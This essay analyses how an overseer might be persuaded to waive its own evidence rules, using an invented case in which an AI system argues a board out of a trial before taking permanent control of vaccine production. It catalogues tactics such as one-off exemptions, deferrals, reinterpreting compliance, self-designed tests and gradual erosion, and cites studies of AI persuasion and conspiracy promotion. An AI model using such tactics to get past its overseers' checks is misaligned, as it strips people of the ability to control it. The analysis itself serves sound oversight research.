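# Persuading overseers to waive or weaken their own evidence rules

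## Evidence rules and the ways to argue them away

An evidence rule is a requirement, set in advance, that certain evidence exist before someone may make a decision. Medicines regulators, aviation authorities and, more recently, companies deciding whether to release an AI model work under such rules. For example, a company has to run trials before it may sell a drug. The overseer is the person or body with the authority to approve or refuse the decision. The persuader, such as a drug company, a minister or a colleague in a hurry, asks the overseer to set the rule aside. The hard case is a persuader that reasons better than the overseer or knows more about the subject.

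Many evidence rules require independent evidence, meaning evidence whose worth does not depend on trusting the persuader, such as a test that someone else ran. A waiver is a decision not to apply a rule in one case while leaving the rule in force. American administrative lawyers use the word more narrowly. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, uses "waiver" only where Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse someone from a requirement, and "exemption" where that authority is implied. For most overseers, the two are equivalent in practice.

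An overseer may face an AI that is more persuasive than any human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, and they still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, so much of its advantage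 seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly.

The persuasion attempts took place in text chats that typically lasted about 15 minutes. A board would have its own lawyers and a week to think, so the numbers won't carry over directly to a boardroom. Still, it would be unwise to design a rule that depends on the overseer winning the argument.

### The vaccine board

In an invented case, a board of seven must decide whether to give an AI system permanent control of a country's vaccine production. The board's evidence rule first requires a 90-day trial and two tests by outside bodies. The system asks for control now. It argues that an outbreak has begun and that mass production can still stop the disease if it starts within ten days, so waiting for the trial would make the board eighty days too late.

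The trial matters so much here because the board would be giving up control permanently. If it could take control back whenever it liked, it could hand over, watch for bad batches and reverse its decision, and the harm from a mistake would be limited to whatever went wrong before somebody noticed. A test is worth running because its result might change what the board does. No result can do that after an irreversible step, so useful evidence has to come before it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises that people overseeing AI agents should match their intervention to the risk and reversibility of the action, and relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that the agent earns its autonomy. In the vaccine case, the system would earn its autonomy through the trial.

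Waiting also does irreversible harm, such as deaths from the disease on day forty, and the system's argument gets its force from that harm. But while an outbreak is a reason to have vaccine in ten days, it hardly justifies giving anyone permanent control of vaccine production.

### Arguing about the decision and arguing about the rule

The system could argue that it is safe, which is an argument about the decision, or that the board need not test whether it is safe, which is an argument about the rule. The two are easy to confuse in a meeting because both end with the system in charge of the plants, but they rest on different facts. The trial would test whether the system is safe by checking how it behaves when it runs a production line. Whether the board can wait for a trial depends on when the outbreak started, how fast it is spreading and how much harm a delay would do. The system could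 be right about all three and still be unfit to make vaccines.

If the board accepts the argument about the rule and drops the trial, the system no longer has to defend its safety against trial evidence. The board could still vote no, but its members would be voting on their own impression of the system, which they formed largely by talking to it. The outbreak that persuaded them to drop the trial is also the main reason to vote yes.

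Board members may find this argument hard to resist, and *Rules and the Rule of Law*, by the legal philosopher Schauer (1991), helps explain why. Rules generalise, so they fit some cases badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also bars some careful fifteen-year-olds and allows plenty of reckless adults. Someone who looks past a rule in every case and does whatever best serves its purpose is using it as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a rule exists only so far as people treat it as a reason even where it fits badly, so it has to withstand attempts to set it aside in the name of its own purpose.

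The board adopted the trial to protect public health, and the system argues that, this month, the trial endangers public health. The members wrote the rule because they care about public health, so the argument appeals to the concern they are most sympathetic to.

Schauer also compares two police officers, one ordered to ticket everybody who drives faster than fifty-five miles an hour and the other ordered to "ensure safe driving". A driver who wants to talk his way out of a ticket can argue about little except his speed with the first officer, but about a great deal with the second. Schauer sees rules largely as devices for allocating power, and the vaccine rule is one such device. While it stands, the board that wrote it has settled how much evidence is enough. If the board suspends it, that question is open again, and the applicant is better at arguing than anyone else involved.

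### Five forms the request can take

A persuader rarely needs to ask a board to abolish its rule. The system has at least five smaller things it could ask for.

The simplest way to argue a rule away is to ask for a one-off exemption. The system agrees that the rule is a good one but asks the board not to apply it this once, because nobody had such an outbreak in mind when they wrote it. This is a waiver in the strict sense, and it seems to do little harm because the rule still applies to the next case. But giving away permanent control of vaccine production is irreversible, so the board may never face another decision the rule was meant for.

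A deferral sounds even more modest. The system proposes transferring control on day ten, starting the ninety-day trial then, and running the outside tests as soon as the laboratories can manage them. This might be sensible if the board could reverse the step. If the step is permanent, the results arrive too late for the board to act on them, so deferring the evidence amounts to doing without it. The members may not notice, because every item on the list is still due to happen.

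The system can also argue that it has already complied with the rule. If the rule requires a ninety-day trial, it might claim that simulating ninety days of factory operation in one afternoon is enough. If the rule requires an outside test, it might count a review by another company's AI model. It might also offer the board a new measure, such as a reliability score with a pass mark it already exceeds. Requests like these are the hardest to spot because nobody has asked for an exception and the minutes will record that the board followed its rule. They can also be legitimate. ACUS advises agencies to consider letting people apply for relief by demonstrating conduct that achieves the same purpose as full compliance, and a simulation may well be a fair substitute for part of a trial. It matters who judges whether it is, and whether that judge is relying on the persuader's word.

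A formal amendment is the most open of the five. The system asks the board to change the rule through the board's own procedure, so that from then on a ten-day trial is enough for any applicant during a declared outbreak. Everyone can see this happening, it treats all applicants alike, and it usually takes more votes or more time than a waiver. Those are good reasons to prefer it to a quiet exemption. But if the argument for it was bad, an amendment does more damage, because the lower standard stays in place.

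Finally, the persuader can weaken the rule in small steps. The board cuts ninety days to seventy-five because the first two weeks are only setup. Later it cuts seventy-five to sixty because a neighbouring country manages with sixty. Then it lets one outside test count as two if the laboratory is large enough. Each step looks reasonable because of the one before it. Ten days leave little room for this, so a persuader would have to start well before the emergency. A series of exemptions can have the same effect without any change to the rule's text. ACUS recommends that an agency consider revising a regulation after approving a large number of similar waivers, which is plainly right when the regulation is out of date. But a board that somebody was wearing down would also grant many similar waivers, so the board can't tell from the number alone which has happened.

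Overseers who refuse a request to weaken an evidence rule may face it again in another form. For example, they may refuse an exemption and then be told that, on a proper reading of "trial", they never needed to grant one.

### Rules about changing the rule

Suppose the board anticipates this and adds a clause requiring six of its seven votes to change the trial or the outside tests. The system, having persuaded four members, could try to persuade two more, or it could check how the six-vote clause itself can be changed. If the clause is an ordinary bylaw that a simple majority can change, those four members can repeal it and then remove the trial.

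Hungary's parliament did nearly this. Scheppele (2013) told a US government commission that in 1995 parliament had added a requirement for a four-fifths vote before anyone could start drafting a new constitution. But a two-thirds vote was enough to amend the existing one. In 2010 the Fidesz party won 68 percent of the seats with 53 percent of the vote, and a month into its term it used its two-thirds majority to delete the four-fifths requirement.

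The natural repair is to make the six-vote clause cover itself, but that may not settle the matter. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber lays out three possibilities for any rule about changing rules, leaving revolution aside. Either nobody can change it, or people can change it only under a higher rule, which raises the same question again without end, or it can authorise its own change. The Danish jurist Alf Ross held that the last option is a contradiction, because it derives the validity of a new rule from an old rule that is inconsistent with it.

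Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts Ross's point that using a rule to amend itself is contradictory, but denies that this matters. He reports that 47 of the 50 US states have used their constitution's amendment clause to amend that clause, and that lawyers don't find this controversial. He argues that law cannot tolerate a rule that nobody can ever change. Lawmakers have tried to write such rules by stating in the text that they are unchangeable, but courts have typically approved changes anyway.

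If Suber is right, no wording will put the trial beyond argument. The rule is only as strong as the easiest procedure for changing it, and that procedure is only as strong as the easiest way of changing the procedure. The chain ends with people, since legal validity, Suber writes, is "a matter of power and social practice". For the vaccine board, the outcome would depend partly on whether the plant managers would hand over the controls after a four-vote resolution that three members call illegitimate, and a persuader can talk to the plant managers too.

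Procedure is still useful. If an amendment requires thirty days' notice, a system cannot get one passed by citing a ten-day emergency alone. It must first argue that the board should waive the notice period, which is a stranger request and easier to recognise as an attempt to get around the rules. How strictly a body should bind itself in this way is a harder question with its own theoretical literature.

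### When the request is right

The system may be telling the truth. If the outbreak is real, the ten days are accurate, and the system would run the plants well, then the trial leads to deaths and the board learns only that it could safely have skipped the trial. A board that could never waive its rule would eventually do harm by following it. ACUS is wary of waivers and warns that excusing some parties and not others can look like bias or be bias. But it accepts that a general requirement can fit a particular situation poorly, that an emergency can make compliance impossible or impracticable, and that strict adherence may then be undesirable.

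Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, a reply to Schauer, is pessimistic about writing the good exceptions into a rule. His "gap" is between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require. A rule can forbid the right act in some case and still be the best rule available, because people would apply an exception wrongly more often than rightly, or with worse results. Making the exception very general does not help. A rule that amounts to "follow this rule unless the reasons against following it are stronger" is hardly a rule, since people would weigh the reasons just as they would have without it.

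Schauer prefers presumptive rules, which people follow unless the reasons against doing so exceed a set weight. Alexander answers that those reasons will sometimes be strong enough to make following the rule wrong but still fall short of that weight, so the presumption will require the wrong act. He also expects people to break presumptive rules more often than absolute ones. The vaccine board would face a further problem that neither of them discusses, because it would learn how weighty the reasons are mostly from the party that needs them to outweigh the rule.

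Alexander himself thinks the authority should keep the rule, the person who faces the exceptional case should break it if that is right, and it may still be good to punish that person. He admits this arrangement is highly unstable, because people find it difficult to punish someone for an act they agree was correct. It would be even less stable on the vaccine board, where the same seven people wrote the rule, have to follow it, and would have to punish anyone who broke it.

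Alexander thinks people can be too fallible to judge a case and still be fit to write the rule for it, because rule-writers may have more expertise or may be deciding under better conditions. The vaccine board had better conditions when it chose ninety days, since there was no outbreak, no deadline and no applicant at the table with an interest in the number. But the board sitting today knows that people are falling ill, which it didn't know then. If the members can confirm the ten days for themselves, from hospitals or from another country's health agency, their present judgement of the urgency has a good claim to be the better one. They still know no more than they did then about whether this system is fit to hold the country's vaccine production permanently, and nothing in the system's case about the outbreak bears on that question.

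## What a convincing case for a waiver proves

Suppose the system convinces every member of the vaccine board that the trial can be skipped. The members have learned less from this if the system would probably have convinced them even if skipping the trial were a mistake. If it can make a good case for anything, its good case for skipping the trial is very weak evidence that they should skip it.

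### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the exception is warranted, meaning a board that knew all the facts would skip the trial. The observation is that the system has convinced the board. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, and under it the board multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio to get its new odds.

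Suppose the board starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the exception is warranted, perhaps because about three in ten earlier requests turned out to be justified. The handover is permanent, so the board wants to be 90 percent sure. The system reasons better than the members do, and it convinces them 90 percent of the time when the exception is warranted and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such requests, 300 are warranted, and the system convinces the board on 270 of them. The other 700 are unwarranted, and it convinces the board on 560 of them. The exception is therefore warranted in 270 of the 830 cases where the board is convinced, or about 32.5 percent, which is only two and a half points higher than where the board started.

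| What the board observes | Chance of this if the exception is warranted | Chance of this if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the exception is warranted, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superior persuader convinces it | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 32.5% |
| An ordinary advocate convinces it | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| An outside test comes back positive | 90% | 2% | 45 | 95% |

The three sources say yes equally often when the exception is warranted, so they differ only in how often they say yes when it isn't. To raise its confidence that the exception is warranted from 30 percent to 90 percent, the board needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21. A persuader that wins 90 percent of its good cases provides that only if it wins no more than about 4 percent of its bad ones. The board has little apparent reason to believe this of a party that reasons better than the board does.

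The board would learn more if the system failed to persuade it than if it succeeded. A superior persuader fails with 10 percent of its good cases and 20 percent of its bad ones, so a failure would lower the chance that the case is good from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

Hearing more arguments from the same system doesn't help much either, because whatever made the first one convincing probably made the second one convincing too. By contrast, if two ordinary advocates worked separately and both convinced the board, the chance would rise to about 97 percent.

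These numbers are invented, and 80 percent may look unfair to the persuader. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the real ones in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people to answer two-option quiz questions correctly. A persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to steer each person towards an assigned answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. People gave Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was right and 45.7 percent of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.9. For the human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 percent, a ratio of about 2.4. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, so people's agreement with it was weaker evidence that its answer was right. A board starting from 30 percent would get to about 45 percent with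 Claude's ratio and 51 percent with the humans'.

Even those ratios probably make the persuaders look better than they were. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right, so many of those who followed good advice would have chosen the same answer without it. A board that knows little about vaccine production would be less able to resist bad advice, which would push the ratio closer to one.

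The quiz takers did get warier. Those who had stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5 percent of the time, against 72.6 percent). Bad advice from human persuaders had no such effect. A board can learn the same wariness from earlier dealings with the system on matters it could check, but not from a single permanent decision.

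### When the persuader designs the evidence

Besides talking, the system could offer the board a real test and report the result honestly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a party can gain just by choosing which evidence to produce, even when the other side reasons perfectly and knows what the party is doing.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 percent, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law makes him report everything he finds. If his investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every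 guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

The judge hasn't made a mistake, because given what she sees, convicting is exactly as good as acquitting. But the investigation hasn't made her more accurate. She is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

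In a two-way choice like this one, the highest approval rate a persuader can achieve is the starting probability divided by the standard. Here, the starting probability that an exception is warranted is 30 percent. If the vaccine board holds to a 90 percent standard, a system that designs its own test can win approval 33 percent of the time, with a test that passes every warranted exception and one in 21 unwarranted ones. If somebody talks the board down to 50 percent, the system can win 60 percent of the time. A fully accurate test would lead to approval only for the 30 percent of requests that are warranted, so the additional approvals are wrong. They amount to about three per 100 requests under the stricter standard and 30 under the looser one.

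Board members considering a waiver may expect a lower standard to let in the cases that narrowly missed the old one. In this model, lowering the standard also changes the evidence the persuader brings. A persuader facing a 50 percent standard has no reason to run the careful test it would have run for a 90 percent standard.

The model makes strong assumptions. Both sides start from the same probability, and the persuader can't falsify or hide the result. The receiver applies Bayes' theorem correctly, sees how the persuader designed the test and has no other information. Kamenica and Gentzkow think that drug trials come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, since companies have to submit the design to the regulator before they collect data. They also prove that no other form of communication would let a persuader do better against the same rational receiver, so 33 and 60 percent are upper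 limits.

The limits hold only if the overseer correctly judges how persuasive the system is. Suppose the board mistakes the superior persuader from the earlier example for an ordinary advocate. Each time the system convinces it, the board will think the exception has a 79 percent chance of being warranted, when the real chance is 32.5 percent. With a 50 percent standard, it would grant 83 requests out of 100, and 56 of those would be wrong. With a 90 percent standard, it would still refuse, because 79 percent is below the threshold. A strict standard therefore leaves some room for misjudging the persuader.

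### Fixing the standard before the research starts

The prosecutor gets only one investigation, and the judge cannot demand another. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) examines what changes when the overseer has more power. In its model, a company pays for research whose results arrive gradually and in public. The company wants approval whether its product is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and cannot reverse an approval.

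Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. In the first, the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request. It stops its research as soon as the evidence barely justifies approval, and the regulator, like the judge, gains nothing from the research. In the second, the regulator can refuse to decide until it has seen more evidence. In the third, the regulator also sets the standard before the research begins. They see a similar progression in American drug law. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to submit safety data. The regulator gradually gained the power to ask for more, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, amendments let it set standards for every stage of testing.

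If research costs nothing and nobody minds waiting, a standard fixed in advance prevents both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. The power to keep asking for more evidence is enough to achieve the same result. The vaccine system's request would take that power away by making the board decide within ten days on the evidence it has already seen. This would return the board to the first arrangement, where research does not benefit the overseer.

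When research is expensive, a strict standard makes the company give up early, sometimes on a good product. A regulator that can commit itself therefore does best to promise a somewhat lower standard than it would insist on if it decided as it went along, and both sides gain. Once the company has met the promised standard, the regulator is tempted to ask for more, which is the opposite of the temptation in the vaccine case. Fixing a standard in advance also protects applicants from overseers who keep raising it.

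Henry and Ottaviani find that the take-it-or-leave-it arrangement is best for society when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough. This is the most direct theoretical challenge to a strict evidence rule, but it depends on their measure of social benefit, which includes whatever the company gains from approval. A vaccine board should count the people who fall ill while it waits, but it has no obvious reason to count the system's interest in getting control.

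McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, let the approval standard depend on the results so far and found that the best rule lowers the standard over the course of testing. In an earlier version of his model, as Henry and Ottaviani describe it, the standard stays constant while results are good and falls gradually when bad results would otherwise make the company quit, but never below the point where approval is barely worthwhile. So a falling standard isn't always a sign that somebody has persuaded the overseer to lower it. But the regulator in this model commits to the whole path beforehand, and only test results move the standard along it, not the company's arguments.

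### How people fare against AI persuaders

These models mostly assume an overseer who reasons perfectly, but experiments can test how ordinary people respond to persuasion. The contests in which AI systems beat elite debaters were part of four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems also beat ordinary people by 8.2 percentage points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

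The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but about 12 when limited to human length and speed. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. But by the researchers' figures, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

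People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A board that limited the system to a few short messages would be harder to convince. But the limit might weaken good cases as much as bad ones, and then the board's agreement would be no better evidence than before.

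*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking in the first three experiments rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them.

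A persuader that moves people as far towards falsehood as towards truth has a likelihood ratio of about one. The one sign of an advantage for truth was that 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. A large change of mind may therefore be somewhat better evidence than a small shift that crosses a threshold.

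Remembering that the system is trying to gain control of the plants may not protect board members from being persuaded. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a similar warning in a study of 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent chose one, about what chance would produce. When they used an AI assistant instructed to promote those books, 61.2 percent did. When the researchers also told readers beforehand that the assistant would promote certain products and marked each of those "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop that was not statistically significant.

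The sponsored books were selected at random, so the assistant's enthusiasm for a book was no evidence that the book was good. The labels let readers discount this enthusiasm, but most apparently didn't. Even after the researchers explained everything and let people choose again between the book and a dollar in cash, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

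### From text chats to a boardroom

None of these people was in a board member's position. The political conversations were about policy questions, which often have no right answer, and nothing depended on what people said at the end. A reader who picks a sponsored novel has lost very little and may enjoy it. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give away part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. But giving up part of a pound one has just received is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a country's vaccine production. The quiz comes closest to a board's decision, since it had right answers and paid people for finding them, but it asked about things like trivia and optical illusions.

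A board also answers to outsiders, which may make it harder to mislead than a person alone with a chatbot. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had people write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theories changed both beliefs and posts, while arguments for them changed beliefs but had much less effect on posts. People may be more careful about what they say publicly, which would help a board that has to publish its reasons. But this is a hopeful guess based on mock posts.

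Other differences favour the persuader. The participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes, whereas board members might have worked with the system for months and come to rely on it. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion, but it protects a board less when the decision is irreversible, because the effect then needs to last only until the vote.

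No experiment here had an AI try to persuade a real board with its own staff and a permanent decision to make, so any figure for that case is guesswork. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts about scenarios inside AI companies. On average, the experts estimated that persuasion by a misaligned AI would add 20 to 30 percentage points to the chance of a decision that undermines human control, though they disagreed sharply.

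### Is it irrational to discount a good argument?

A board member could object that she has followed the system's whole argument and found nothing wrong with it. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it, so setting this one aside because its author is clever seems irrational, even a little cowardly.

She is right about soundness, but she has to rely on her own judgement that the argument seems sound, and that judgement is sometimes wrong. It is rarely wrong when she reads arguments by people of her own ability, but it is wrong much more often when something that reasons better than she does has chosen the argument because it would convince her. A board that moves from 30 percent to 32.5 has taken the argument into account and given it the weight it warrants.

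The protest has more force when the board can check an argument without trusting whoever made it. The clearest case is a formal proof, in which the author writes out every step in a language so precise that a simple program can verify it. A sound checker will reject any proof of a false theorem, however clever or dishonest the author is, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing and the likelihood ratio is enormous. If the system supplies such a proof that the plants' control software can never open two particular valves at once, the board should give it full weight. The board still has to confirm that the theorem describes the software running in the plants. Calculations that the board's staff can rerun and records that they can look up keep much of their weight for the same reason.

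Most of the case for a waiver isn't like this. The claim that it will be too late to stop the outbreak after ten days rests on data, a model of how the disease spreads and a choice of which facts to mention. Checking each fact separately won't settle whether the claim is right. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than without that instruction. Without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of its conversations promoting the theories raised belief by about 11 points. It could mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Board members who have verified all twelve facts in a briefing still don't know about a thirteenth that the system left out, so someone other than the system has to look for it.

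Some evidence suggests that this would work. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and used a second AI to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers knew that the first AI had been trying to mislead people. A board would not know this, and it would need the correction before it voted.

A better objection is that the system might be honest. If it never argued for an exception it believed to be unwarranted, it would rarely win a bad case, so its arguments would deserve a lot of weight. Such systems may exist. When Costello and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the same instruction in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. A board couldn't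 tell which kind of system it had from how convincing the system was, though a long record of claims that others had checked would help. Even then, an honest system can be wrong about the outbreak or about itself.

An argument that proves little can still be useful if the board learns from it where to look. The system might say that cases have doubled in two hospitals since Monday. That claim alone proves about as little as the rest of the system's case, but somebody can ring the hospitals that afternoon, and their records are independent evidence. The board could also ask the system what it would expect to see if the exception were not warranted. Someone other than the system should then decide how to look for it because, as the prosecutor's investigation showed, a persuader that designs the test can report every result truthfully and still get as many bad cases through as the standard allows.

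## Deciding how firmly to bind a future decision

A board that expects to face a better arguer could decide beforehand not to act on argument alone. This would be a precommitment, a step someone takes now to restrict their own later choices. Writers on the subject nearly always start with Ulysses (Homer's Odysseus), whose arrangement with his crew resembles the vaccine board's problem.

### Ulysses and his crew

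In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, in Samuel Butler's 1900 translation, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear them anyway, so he tells his men to tie him upright to the mast, and to tie him more tightly if he begs them to set him free. Then he plugs their ears with wax. When the Sirens sing, he longs to hear more and frowns to signal that the men should release him. They row faster instead, and Eurylochus and Perimedes add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

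The arrangement keeps the person who hears the song from acting on it. Ulysses is tied up, and the rowers who control the ship cannot hear. But they can still see what he wants and are used to obeying him, so he orders them in advance to tighten the ropes if he asks to be released. Such an instruction is called a Ulysses contract, a precommitment that tells others to refuse one's own later request for release. Some people with recurring mental illness make similar agreements with their doctors.

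The Sirens tempt Ulysses with knowledge. They promise that a listener will leave "not only charmed, but wiser", because they know everything that happened at Troy and everything that will happen. The Dickinson College Commentaries connect this to his restless curiosity, which had already endangered his crew on two islands. A conscientious board would refuse a bribe, but hearing relevant information seems like part of its job.

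The vaccine board can't copy Ulysses directly, because the same seven people listen to the system and vote. It could split these roles, so that members who talk to the system have no vote on a waiver, and members who vote see only records and test results that someone else has checked. The drawback is that voting members could also miss a genuine warning from the system.

### Which Ulysses should the crew obey?

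In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a November 2025 lecture at Oxford, Pelc asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later orders them to untie him. Both are their captain, and a later order normally replaces an earlier one. The later Ulysses also knows something the earlier one didn't, because he has heard the Sirens' song.

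Spinoza thought that Ulysses' crew obeyed him by refusing to untie him. He applies this to kings in a passage quoted in the political theorist Jon Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which has the same title as Pelc's essay. He argues that the fundamental laws are the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are still obeying him. Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked his men afterwards.

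The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that a person's later thanks prove much about whether others were right to override his wishes. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to seal it. Ahab clearly begs them not to, knowing what will happen to the wound if they stop. Schelling at first thought the case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors. Then he noticed that he was saying so without facing any hot iron. If someone hurts another person to save your life, your gratitude doesn't show that they did right, and he suspected that the Ahab who gives thanks has a similar relation to the Ahab who was in pain. He concluded that he had no way to weigh the pain against the life and was simply taking sides.

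Schelling gave an example from his childhood in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980). He dreamed of exploring Antarctica, and to toughen himself he went to bed with one blanket too few. He woke up cold, cursed himself for leaving the blanket off and resolved to put it back the next night. But he always made the decision at bedtime, when he was warm again. The vaccine board was in a similar position when it chose a ninety-day trial, because nobody was ill yet. Its earlier judgement was calmer, but it was easier to be calm before anyone was suffering the consequences.

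Schelling reports in a note that Elster proposed a test for deciding which of two selves is authentic. The test relies on a difference between them: typically one self plans ahead and arranges to constrain the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode. This works well for Ulysses. It helps less against a persuader that plans, because a board under its influence may have a twenty-year public health strategy that begins with dropping the trial.

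Ulysses' crew could decide whether to obey him without working out which of his wishes were authentic. He had warned them that he would probably beg them to stop. Since they expected him to beg whether or not stopping was a good idea, his begging was no evidence that they should. If he had instead claimed that the hull was leaking, they could have checked. A board can prepare in the same way by writing down, before anyone makes a request, which arguments it expects to hear, including predictable ones such as "An emergency has begun and there is no time for the trial."

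### Passion, expectations and bargaining

Passion is the most familiar reason to bind oneself. Schelling distinguishes it from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure his hotel room has a television. Schelling is interested in the person who asks for a room without one because he knows he will want to watch the film. He prefers now to frustrate a preference he will have later.

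Lawmakers guard against impulsive decisions mainly by requiring delay. They make parliaments read a bill twice, or let offices issue marriage licences only in the daytime. Schelling notes that delay mainly stops an impetuous self that loses control before the waiting period ends. A waiting period would therefore protect a frightened board, but it would do less against a system that can argue just as well thirty days later.

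A second reason applies even when passion plays no part. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can go wrong by always doing what is best at the time, even if everybody agrees on the goal and the government understands the effects of its actions. In one of their examples, it would be better if nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build.

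An invented example shows how the loss arises. Suppose living by the river is worth 20 more to the owners than living on the hill, levees cost the public 50, and floods would otherwise cause 80 in damage. Once people have built by the river, spending 50 to prevent 80 in damage is clearly right. But the country has paid 50 so that some people could gain 20. If the owners had been sure no levees were coming, they would have built on the hill rather than lose 80 to gain 20, and nobody would have lost anything.

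Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem can arise even when a government considers the entire future correctly. When it decides about levees, it leaves out how people's expectations of that decision affected their earlier choices, because those choices are now in the past. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) explains why this was surprising. Citizens' complaints are easy to understand when a despot is greedy or when citizens have conflicting goals, but this problem arises even in a society of identical households.

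The vaccine board faces a version of the flood-plain problem. In spring, the company behind the system decides whether to pay for a ninety-day trial. If it expects the board to waive the trial in an emergency, it can save money by skipping the trial. When an outbreak starts in autumn, the board faces an untested system and a real emergency, and a waiver might be the best choice left. This is a stronger argument for a firm rule than the board's weaknesses, since it holds even if the members judge every case perfectly. But it depends on the company believing that the rule will hold, and it is weak where nobody could have prepared the evidence in time.

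Bargaining gives people a further reason to limit their own choices. Schelling points out that people can influence what others do by restricting their own freedom, because others act on what they expect. A promise is powerful only if people believe that the promiser has to keep it. A persuader that knows the board can't waive the trial has less reason to look for the perfect argument and more reason to start the trial. Threats to withdraw its help would also achieve less. Elster notes that anger can be a reason for precommitment or a device for achieving it, since people bind themselves against anger and also commit themselves to anger to get their way.

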